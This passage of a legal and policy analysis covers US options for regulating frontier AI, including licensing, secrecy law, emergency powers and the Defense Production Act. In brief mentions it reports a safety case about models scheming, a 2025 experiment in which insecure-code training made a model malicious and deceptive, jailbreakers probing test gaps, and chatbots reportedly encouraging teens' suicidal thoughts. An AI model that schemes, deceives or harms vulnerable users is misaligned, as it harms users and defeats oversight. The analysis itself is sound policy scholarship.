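| Afterwards | Side-effect reports, further studies, withdrawal | Continuing safety measures, possible recall |

The proposal reached the White House after Anthropic announced Mythos. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were considering an order under which future models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) reports that he was concerned about models that create security vulnerabilities. He gave no threshold and did not say what would count as proof.

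White House chief of staff Susie Wiles reportedly played down his remarks inside the administration. Görgen (2026) points out in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that the draft order Trump declined to sign on 21 May already contained the disclaimer of mandatory licensing. The version Trump signed in June cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30. His departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the Financial Times in July that "there will not be an FDA for AI", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*.

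Others continued to support the idea. On 10 June, Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing by an agency like the FAA, with power to block or reverse a release (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). Two days later, the Commerce Department shut off his company's models without any such law. In July, Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body under government oversight, modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. It would test models for cyber, biological and deception risks. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but later a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the American market, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

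Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, wants the strictest test. He says companies should give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm, and he cites thalidomide to argue that suing after the harm is done is too late (Tom's Guide, *'We would have been better off never developing it'*).

### What a model is for

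A drug company applies for approval to treat a particular disease, so the FDA knows which patients the trials should study and what they should measure. Doctors may then prescribe the drug for other purposes, but the company may not advertise it for those purposes. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable set of defined uses, since the same model drafts contracts, writes software and answers questions about a rash.

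Engineers face a similar difficulty with safety cases, the structured arguments that companies in dangerous industries write to show that a system is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition that limits the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment". Google DeepMind has written a safety case arguing that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the argument covered only Google's internal use, so a company that built the model into its own product could not rely on it.

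A regulator could approve a model for some settings and not others, as under Salvador's proposed deployment card. A developer that controls access through its own servers could enforce those limits, but it would have to guess what each customer is doing.

### What a test can measure

Hinton's standard is harder to apply to a model than to a drug. A patient who takes a drug usually gets both the benefit and the side effects, so a trial can compare them in the same people. If a model helps a million programmers and one criminal, the programmers benefit, but the harm falls on the criminal's victims, who may never have used the model. The 2009 tobacco test is a closer precedent because it includes effects on non-users. But it also requires officials to predict people's behavior, which they do less reliably than they measure medical outcomes such as heart attacks.

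Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) suggests starting with cyberattacks, because testers can see whether a model has exploited a software flaw. This would be a usable threshold for deciding which models need review. It would not settle whether to release them, because security teams need the same ability to find and repair flaws.

Rare failures are also a problem when testing AI models. Suppose a model passes a million tests without once giving dangerous help. By the formula used for drug trials, its failure rate could still be three in a million, or 3,000 failures a day if it answers a billion requests a day. Even that estimate assumes the tests resemble real use, and people who write jailbreaks deliberately look for weaknesses the tests missed, a problem that drug trials don't have.

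The gradual exposure used in drug trials transfers much better to AI models. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos resembled an early trial phase. Recall can also work better than it did in 1937, when Massengill's customers already had the bottles, because a developer can cut off access to a model it hosts. It can't recall published weights, so a regulator would have to demand much stronger evidence before allowing their publication.

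### Changes, speed and staff

A drug's formula stays the same unless its maker gets permission to change it, but an AI developer may retrain a model after release, and customers can alter its behaviour by fine-tuning it or connecting it to other software. An approval would soon no longer describe the product in use. Requiring a new review of every change would solve this, but it would also delay fixes to the model's safeguards.

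A ten-month review of an AI model, like the FDA's for medicines, would last longer than the American lead over China that Hassabis estimated, and few people propose one. The 30 days in Trump's order and Hassabis's plan are enough to run existing tests but probably too few to investigate an unexpected result, so a regulator would need the power to pause the review period, as the FDA does when an application is incomplete.

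The government has few people to evaluate AI models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had completed 40 evaluations by May 2026 with about 30 staff, and had received $30 million since 2024. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that most researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. This need not rule out approval before sale, since drug companies also run their own trials, but the FDA can send inspectors and has enough specialists to notice a bad study.

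Görgen objects to the choice of regulator. The FDA consults the public on its rules, publishes its evaluations and can be taken to court, whereas the National Security Agency tests models in secret. His criticism of the American arrangement is strong, but he exaggerates the FDA's independence when he contrasts it with Trump's sudden change of mind. In February 2026 the FDA reversed its refusal to review a Moderna vaccine, partly because of White House frustration, according to Fierce Biotech's *White House frustration fueled FDA’s Moderna walkback*.

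Opponents of licensing found the secrecy of the Fable order worse than the bureaucracy they had feared. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, which had warned against Hassett's plan, compares the order to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk without explaining why. Drug approval is slow and expensive, but a company can read the requirements before it spends the money.

### Medical AI

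The FDA already has jurisdiction over AI sold for medical purposes. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, with exceptions for some tools whose reasoning a doctor can check. By mid-2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images.

Nearly all AI medical devices authorised by the FDA reached the market by showing that they were "substantially equivalent" to an existing device, which seldom requires a clinical trial. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, often within a year of authorisation and often without a prior clinical trial. Those figures do not prove that trials would have caught the faults, but they do show that FDA approval can require much less clinical evidence for software than for a pill.

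In 2022, Congress allowed companies to submit a plan for future software changes along with a medical device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can, for example, retrain its scan-reading software on images from a new type of scanner and release the update once it passes the agreed tests. This is the most useful part of health law for a frontier AI regulator to copy, although the developer of a general-purpose model could list far fewer of its changes in advance.

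The device rules have a large gap because they depend on what the maker says the product is for. An app sold as a treatment for depression is a device, but a general chatbot usually is not, even if millions of people tell it they are depressed. When an FDA advisory committee discussed mental health devices based on generative AI in November 2025, the agency had not yet authorised any.

### Chatbots, children and mental health

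States have passed laws to address that gap. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering AI therapy unless a licensed professional provides it, with fines of up to $10,000. A New York law that took effect in November requires AI companions (chatbots designed for continuing personal relationships) to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and refer the user to crisis services. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules. It also requires companies to remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break, at least every three hours.

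Federal officials mostly gathered information. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The next month senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors.

Lawmakers' arguments relied heavily on individual deaths. Parents of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, told a Senate hearing that chatbots had encouraged their sons' suicidal thoughts. Sponsors of the GUARD Act said that more than 70 per cent of American children used these products, a figure that matches a Common Sense Media survey of teenagers. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

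None of this shows how often a chatbot makes someone's distress worse. Many of those 1.2 million people would have been in distress anyway, and some may have found help. But the records of the two boys' conversations gave lawmakers specific behaviour to prohibit. A duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis line is a small burden even if the danger turns out to be smaller than lawmakers feared, but a ban would require better evidence.

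Some evidence, however, suggests that therapy chatbots can help. In a trial published in March 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College gave about half of 210 adults with mental health problems access to Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built. After four weeks, symptoms among users with depression had fallen by 51 per cent on average, far more than among those still waiting for access. The trial was small, and staff monitored the conversations for danger. Even if the treatment did well in a larger trial, a company could not offer it in Illinois without a licensed therapist.

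## Secrecy orders and limits on publication

American law usually regulates products but not the knowledge behind them. A drug company needs approval to sell a new medicine, for example, but any chemist may publish the formula. A few legal powers restrict the knowledge itself, nearly always on national security grounds. The strictest is in the Atomic Energy Act, which some people see as a model for keeping dangerous AI research secret. These powers can be challenged under the First Amendment because sharing information is a form of speech.

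### Secret from the start

Most government secrets begin when an official decides to classify something, but the Atomic Energy Act makes some information secret without such a decision. The Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material that fuels them, and on the use of that material to produce energy. Information that fits the definition is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains that the rule covers private research as well as government laboratories. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, without seeing a government document, would have created Restricted Data.

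It is a crime to pass on such data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the country or help a foreign one. Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'* that the government need not show that anyone classified, leaked or stole the information.

Physicists practised this kind of secrecy before Congress required it. In 1940 a group reportedly led by Leo Szilard began withholding papers that might help Germany build a bomb. One of these papers showed that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Mark and Scher cite this history in their study of AI research. The history is good evidence that withholding a single result can slow a rival, but Szilard needed the agreement of only a small group of scientists who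 feared the same enemy.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made wartime powers over patents permanent, according to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026). The patent office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be "detrimental to national security", the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. Inventors can go to prison for breaking an order and can ask for compensation if they obey it.

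At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to the patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Over the previous twelve months the office imposed 356 new orders, up from 45 in 2020, and lifted only 40. The Navy asked for 168 of the new orders and the Air Force for 113. *Your patent sucks*, an online video, gives a more recent total of 6,543.

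Most orders cover inventions that the government helped to fund (Federation of American Scientists, 2016), so they rarely surprise the inventor. The hard cases are "John Doe" orders, which stop private inventors who took no government money from disclosing their inventions. There were 21 new ones in 2013 and 18 in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought these orders especially vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, but knew of nobody who had brought one. It is also hard to judge whether officials use the power sparingly, because as of 2018 they had not released their criteria.

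The Act matters less for AI than one might expect from the totals, because it mainly affects people who apply for patents. An AI developer can instead keep a new training method as a trade secret or post it online.

### The hydrogen bomb article

A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before it is published. American courts distrust such bans more than punishment afterwards, because the public never sees what was suppressed. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court accepted that the government could ban some publications in advance, such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government must prove that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Only one other justice joined his opinion,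 but lower courts have used the test since.

The government passed that test once, in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security. The editors asked the Energy Department to check the article's accuracy. Officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and the government sued.

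Judge Robert Warren banned publication of the technical parts on 26 March. His opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), concedes that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement". But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country build one sooner by sparing it some dead ends. He thought the case differed from that of the Pentagon Papers in three important ways. The Papers were historical, the government had given no convincing reason why printing them would harm national security, and no statute specifically prohibited their publication. He also relied on the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine would be a mistake someone could correct later, but wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war.

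The magazine then discovered that two government reports containing the same key ideas had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library for years, because officials had declassified them by mistake. In June Warren kept the ban in place. He reasoned in his second *United States v. Progressive, Inc* opinion (1979) that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and that nobody could tell whether a foreign scientist had read them.

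In September the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter that revealed much of the secret. The government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled, and Morland's article appeared in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No higher court has decided whether the government may ban the publication of information that a private citizen worked out independently.

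Warren's ruling is a weak precedent even apart from that. An article that might speed up a years-long weapons programme does not do "immediate" damage in the ordinary sense. His comparison of risks is more persuasive, but it has no obvious limit. By that reasoning, a small chance of an enormous disaster would outweigh almost any loss of free speech, so the outcome would depend on how readily a judge believed the government's prediction.

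### Two papers on bird flu

The Federation of American Scientists warned Warren that genetic engineering might one day cause a similar conflict. It did in 2011, when teams at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the University of Wisconsin had made a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals and planned to publish their results in *Science* and *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams.

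In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, asked the authors and the journals to leave out the methods and other details that might let someone repeat the work. The board had no power to enforce its request. The journals were willing to consider cuts if the government arranged to give the full text to scientists who needed it, but officials never set up a system for doing so. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

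The board changed its mind in March, after seeing revised papers and hearing new evidence about the risks. It accepted that the details might help countries recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. It voted for full publication of both papers, unanimously for the Wisconsin paper and by 12 to 6 for the Rotterdam paper.

The Dutch government had meanwhile told the Rotterdam team that it needed an export licence to send its paper to *Science*, under European rules on dual-use technology. The team's leader called this censorship but applied, and received the licence in late April. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the licence requirement was lawful. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the requirement was lawful, because the team already had its licence.

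American officials objected to the papers more strongly than the Dutch did, but they could only make a request. The Dutch government had legal power because its export law could cover scientific manuscripts as well as equipment. The US government had used its own export law in much the same way against cryptographers in the 1990s, and two of them sued.

### When source code is speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it along with the source code. The State Department told him he needed a munitions licence for both, although it later exempted the paper. He sued in 1995 and won in the trial court.

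The government appealed and lost by two votes to one in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint. Such a restraint can be lawful if officials must decide quickly and a court can promptly review the decision. But the export rules had no deadline once a case reached the president, no judicial review, and no standard beyond consistency with national security and foreign policy.

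Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow. She did not hold that all software is speech, and she expressed no opinion on machine-readable object code. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people want encryption code for what it does and have no interest in discussing it.

Fletcher's opinion stood for less than five months. In September 1999 a majority of the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and their order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion. The government loosened its encryption rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to the trial court. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but in 2003 the trial judge ruled that he had no standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Fletcher's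 opinion remains influential, but no court has to follow it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a more lasting ruling. He wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter but required a licence for an electronic version if it contained controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), three Sixth Circuit judges held unanimously that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A court still considers what the code can do when it weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. The government must show that the harm it cites is real and that the restriction would reduce it. The judges did not decide whether the export rules met that test. They sent the case back so the trial court could consider the looser rules of 2000. Their holding on source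 code still binds federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

### Would a ban on AI research survive?

Mark and Scher consider two policies. Congress could let officials classify dangerous AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for bomb designs, or it could require companies to get a licence before releasing a model. Mark and Scher first ask which parts of an AI system count as speech.

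They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run models, because people write, teach and discuss them, much as cryptographers did with Snuffle. A company's private code may get less protection than a professor's. Model weights probably get none, in their view, because nobody can read trillions of numbers as an argument. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect, although Fletcher left that question open. The comparison is still reasonable, but a researcher who publishes weights so that others can check an experiment could reply that scientists in the field do use them to communicate.

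Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment protects a model's answers when a person uses the model to say something, even if the model words the message badly. Readers also have a right to receive information, which the Supreme Court applied to foreign propaganda in 1965. But Mark and Scher doubt that courts will soon treat a model as a speaker with its own rights.

If AI research is speech, enforcing a classification order against someone who wants to publish it would be a prior restraint. Stewart's test would apply, and Mark and Scher expect the government to struggle to meet it. The power of a hydrogen bomb was well known in 1979, but when they wrote in September 2025, they saw no comparable demonstration for AI. The government would now have better evidence against a paper that explained how to give any model Mythos's skill at attacking software. It would still have to show that the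 paper itself would cause immediate damage, and most AI papers describe one small improvement among thousands.

Licensing the release of models should be easier to defend. Courts accept some licensing of speech if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, judges can review them and the government has to justify a refusal. The voluntary review that began in August 2026 would fail these conditions if officials made it compulsory, because its standards are secret. A test that blocked answers about biological weapons might count as regulating the content of speech, in which case the government would also need a compelling reason and a narrow rule. Mark and Scher find support in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack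 was imminent. By that reasoning, officials could act on a future danger. Mark and Scher expect judges to find the danger of biological weapons more convincing than that of losing control over AI.

### Why Congress would have to act

No existing law lets an agency classify AI research in general. Mark and Scher expect the major questions doctrine to stop officials from stretching an old statute to cover it. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

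Their other reason is that the usual procedure is slow. A major rule can spend 90 days in White House review, another 30 to 60 in public comment and up to 90 more in a final review. Getting permission to send companies a standard questionnaire can take another 208 days or more. By then the models would have changed, so Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this procedure. Congress could safely shorten the White House reviews, but it would have to keep judicial review, because courts are unlikely to uphold a licensing scheme for speech without it.

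The Atomic Energy Act already covers a small part of the problem. Its definition of Restricted Data does not depend on who produced the data, so Princeton CITP thinks it may well apply to AI models. If a chatbot worked out an accurate and still-secret detail of a nuclear weapon's design, its answer could be Restricted Data before anyone had read it. The Act does not cover improved methods for training the chatbot.

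### Leaks and safety research

Mark and Scher admit that secrecy would be extremely hard to enforce. Even people with security clearances leak. In 2023 authorities arrested Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, for sharing top-secret documents about the war in Ukraine in an online chat group. Prosecutors often avoid trials in such cases because proving the leak can mean revealing more secrets. AI research involves many thousands of people without clearances, in many countries. An American order would not bind a laboratory in China that made the same discovery.

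A leak would also do more damage than in the nuclear case. Warren took some comfort in the fact that a bomb requires a large industry as well as a design, whereas a better training method is useful to anyone who already has enough chips. That strengthens the case for keeping a truly dangerous method secret, but it also means the secrecy has to be nearly perfect. The leading companies already hide many of their best methods from competitors, so a classification law would mostly restrict academics and companies that publish openly.

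Some of those people work on safety, and their findings are often useful to attackers too. Mark and Scher mention a 2025 experiment in which training a model to write insecure code sometimes made it malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. Someone could use that result to corrupt a model on purpose, but developers also needed it to check their own training data. A secrecy rule would force officials to choose between those uses before other scientists had tested whether the result was correct. The Ninth Circuit recognised the value of such testing in cryptography, where publishing code lets other experts look for flaws.

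Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to test AI models for nuclear knowledge, but testing in government laboratories can reduce the problem. An outside researcher who gets a model to describe a weapon may not know whether the answer is accurate, and could commit a crime by sending it to a colleague who does. A bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026 would have the Energy Department's national laboratories test advanced models for such risks (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). The laboratories employ people who know the secrets and may lawfully discuss them with one another. If Congress classified research on deceptive AI, the government would first have to recruit comparable experts from the companies and universities that the law would restrict.

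## Emergency orders and defence production orders

Officials can use export licences, drug approvals and secrecy orders at any time. Other powers require a declared emergency, or are ones that officials interpret much more broadly during an emergency. Between 2020 and 2025, American officials relied on such powers to stop landlords from evicting tenants, to make employees get vaccinated or tested, and to tax imports from nearly every country. The Supreme Court rejected all three measures. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, gives the president some strong powers over industry without a declared emergency, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report large training runs.

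### An unusual and extraordinary threat

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 grants the broadest economic power. To use it, a president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat", mainly from abroad, to the country's security, foreign relations or economy, and declare a national emergency. Because the economy is a separate ground, officials do not have to present economic harm as a security problem. Once the emergency is declared, the president can act against transactions in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Act lists nine verbs, including "investigate", "block", "regulate" and "prohibit", and 11 kinds of transaction, such as use, transfer and importation. Justice Elena Kagan has multiplied them to get 99 possible actions.

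A president can easily declare an emergency that is then hard to end. The government maintains that courts cannot review the declaration, and Congress can overturn it only with a resolution that the president may veto. Dozens of emergencies under the Act are still in force, including the first, declared in 1979 during the Iranian hostage crisis. The ban on Kaspersky's software also relied on the Act.

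In 1988 Congress passed the Berman Amendment, which prevents the president from using the Act to restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and news, unless certain export controls already cover them. Two federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Legion, the company that sued over the Fable order, has argued that the model and its answers are informational materials too. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on that order, emergency economic powers are an even weaker basis for it than export law, partly because of this exemption. The Treasury, which runs most American sanctions, applies the exemption only to material that already exists. That helps the government's case for restricting a chatbot's answers, which the model generates after the customer asks, but not its case for restricting the weights of a finished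 model.

### Tariffs without a tariff law

In early 2025 Trump declared emergencies on two grounds. He said that illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China had created a "public health crisis", and that trade deficits had hollowed out American manufacturing. In response to the drugs, he imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 per cent on most Chinese goods. In response to the trade deficits, he imposed a tariff of at least 10 per cent on imports from every trading partner, with higher rates for dozens of countries. By April the combined rate on most Chinese goods had reached 145 per cent.

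Several small businesses and 12 states sued. In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided on 20 February, six justices agreed that the Act does not authorise tariffs at all. They did not consider whether the two emergencies were real. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", and Chief Justice John Roberts gave several reasons why these do not include a power to tax:

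- Many statutes let officials "regulate" something, but the government could not name one in which the word covers taxation. The Securities and Exchange Commission regulates share trading and cannot tax it.
- The Act applies the same verb to exports, which the Constitution forbids anyone to tax.
- When Congress does let a president set tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and adds limits, such as a maximum of 15 per cent for 150 days.
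- No president had used the Act for tariffs in nearly half a century.

Under the ruling, a president who declares an emergency can ban a foreign product but cannot put a tariff of 1 per cent on it. The government, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh in the main dissent, argued that a power to prohibit imports should include the milder step of taxing them. Roberts replied that a tariff is a different kind of measure because it raises money, a power the Constitution gives to Congress. The ruling changes little for a president who wants to stop a technology, because the Act still gives the president the power to "block" and "prohibit".

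### Smallpox, evictions and vaccines

The classic American ruling on public health powers is *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). During a smallpox outbreak, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, required adults to be vaccinated or pay a $5 fine. Henning Jacobson refused to do either, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 7–2. Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that a community may protect itself against an epidemic, and that judges should step in only if a measure has "no real or substantial relation" to public health or plainly violates constitutional rights.

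*Jacobson* gives health officials broad discretion, but it concerned a state. States have a general power to protect their residents' health, whereas a federal agency has only the powers Congress has given it. The main dispute over federal measures during the Covid pandemic was therefore about what old statutes meant.

In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) temporarily banned landlords from evicting many tenants who could not pay. It reasoned that evicted people would move in with others and spread the virus. A 1944 law lets the agency make regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease between states or from abroad, and gives examples such as fumigation, pest control and the destruction of infected animals. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), the Supreme Court voted six to three to end the ban. The majority thought the examples showed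 that Congress meant measures aimed directly at the disease. It added that, on the CDC's reading, the agency could also have ordered free grocery deliveries to the sick. The dissenters answered that the law's words were broad and that Congress had allowed even greater restrictions, such as quarantine.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had a more recent statute and an explicit emergency power. It can issue a temporary standard at once if workers face a "grave danger". In November 2021 it ordered employers with at least 100 staff to require workers to get vaccinated or to wear masks and test weekly. The rule covered 84 million people. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (January 2022), six justices blocked it because Congress had authorised the agency to regulate the dangers of work, and people could catch Covid anywhere. The three dissenters stressed the emergency provision and the scale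 of the crisis.

On the same day, the Court voted five to four to let the Department of Health require vaccination at hospitals and nursing homes that take federal health insurance money. That rule covered about 10 million workers, so size alone did not decide these cases. Congress had told the department to set conditions that protect patients, and the department had long required hospitals to control infections. Vaccinating nurses also protects patients much more directly than stopping evictions over unpaid rent slows an epidemic.

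### The major questions doctrine

Under the doctrine that grew out of the tobacco case, judges ask whether a measure is important enough to need clear permission from Congress. They consider how much money or how many people it affects, whether officials have used the statute that way before, and whether the agency normally handles the subject. Justice O'Connor's tobacco opinion treated the importance of the subject as one reason among several, but since 2021 it has often been decisive.

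| Case | Words in the statute | What officials tried to do | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Realtors* (2021) | "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | Stop evictions | Nearly $50 billion |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "safe and healthful working conditions" | Require vaccines or tests | 84 million workers |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "best system of emission reduction" | Shift power generation away from coal | Billions of dollars in compliance costs |
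| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | "waive or modify" student loan rules | Cancel student debt | $430 billion |
| *Learning Resources* (2026) | "regulate ... importation" | Impose tariffs | $4 trillion off projected deficits |

The government lost all five cases by six votes to three, but the tariff case split the justices along new lines. Only Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied the doctrine, and they disagree about what it is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress by denying officials an extraordinary power unless the statute clearly grants it. Barrett treats it as part of reading any text sensibly, because a reasonable reader would not expect Congress to hand over a huge decision in vague words. She would therefore accept less obvious signs that Congress meant to hand over the decision.

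Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result by ordinary interpretation, without using the doctrine. Gorsuch accused the three of inconsistency, saying that Kagan and Sotomayor had read broad words generously in the pandemic cases and were now reading equally broad words narrowly. Kagan replied that she had not converted to the doctrine. Gorsuch has a point about the breadth of the language, but Kagan had a specific reason for her reading of "regulate", which was that Congress never uses the word to mean "tax".

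Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito had applied the doctrine against the Biden administration but dissented in the tariff case, where Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Roberts rejected exceptions for emergencies and for foreign affairs, but he tied the foreign affairs part to tariffs, over which the Constitution gives the president no peacetime power of his own. He left open whether the doctrine applies to other powers that touch on foreign affairs. A president who restricted AI would almost certainly cite foreign threats, so the government might begin with three sympathetic justices. It is uncertain how strictly the other six would read the statute.

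### Orders that go to the front of the queue

The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally had seven parts. In 1953 Congress let four of them expire, including the powers to requisition property and to set wages and prices, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The surviving parts let the president reorder private production, pay companies to expand it, and collect information about it.

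A priority order, also called a rated order, is a government contract that a company must normally accept and fill before its other work. There are two ratings, DX and DO, and DX orders come before DO orders, which come before all unrated orders. A related power lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the need cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption.

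These powers apply beyond the armed forces. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) quotes the Defense Production Act's definition of national defence, which covers energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space as well as military production. Congress added emergency preparedness to the definition in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003. The Act defines critical infrastructure by the harm its loss would do to national security, including economic security and public health.

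In March 2020 Trump told officials to use the Act to make General Motors build ventilators, and the Department of Health then ordered 30,000 of them for $489 million. Officials also gave priority ratings to orders for masks and for the chemicals and equipment that vaccine makers needed. In December 2020 rated vaccine orders displaced other production at Catalent, a contract manufacturer, and interrupted the supply of Tepezza, a drug for a disease that can damage eyesight, until the following spring.

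During the pandemic, officials used the priority power for its traditional purpose of increasing production, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI. The Federal Emergency Management Agency also used the allocation power, in an April 2020 rule that barred exporters from sending certain masks and gloves abroad without its approval. The memorandum overlooks this rule when it describes the allocation power as unused since the Cold War. The Act has therefore been used to restrict trade as well as to increase production, although the restriction was still meant to get supplies to American hospitals.

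### The duty to report training runs

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from companies. The Commerce Department normally uses it for surveys of industries that matter to defence, and last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. A company that refuses to answer can be fined up to $10,000.

Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Act to impose a much more demanding kind of survey on companies developing dual-use foundation models, as the order defined them. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, a company had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that the AI Diffusion Rule later used for weights. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech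 Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to make disclosures.

Developers had to report their training plans and how they protected them, who held the model's weights and how securely, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. Commerce was collecting reports by late January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which it expected to cover at most 15 companies.

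Critics in Congress and the technology industry objected that the Act was about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI rightly finds both arguments legally dubious. A duty to report does not restrict anything, and section 705 does not depend on a declared emergency. A better objection is that section 705 covers only information needed to administer the Act. The usual one-time survey shows whether an industry can supply what the country needs, while Biden wanted continuing reports on whether products were dangerous. Commerce answered that the armed forces would come to depend on these models and had to know that they were safe and reliable. That is plausible, but the same reasoning would justify safety reports from almost any industry that sells to the Pentagon.

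No court settled the argument. Nobody sued before Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Commerce never completed its permanent rule.

### An Act with a few days left

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950. Those provisions lapsed in October 2025. Congress revived them that November until January 2026, then extended them to 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for a stopgap spending law, moves the expiry date to 11 December 2026. Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). As of early December, no extension beyond 11 December is publicly known.

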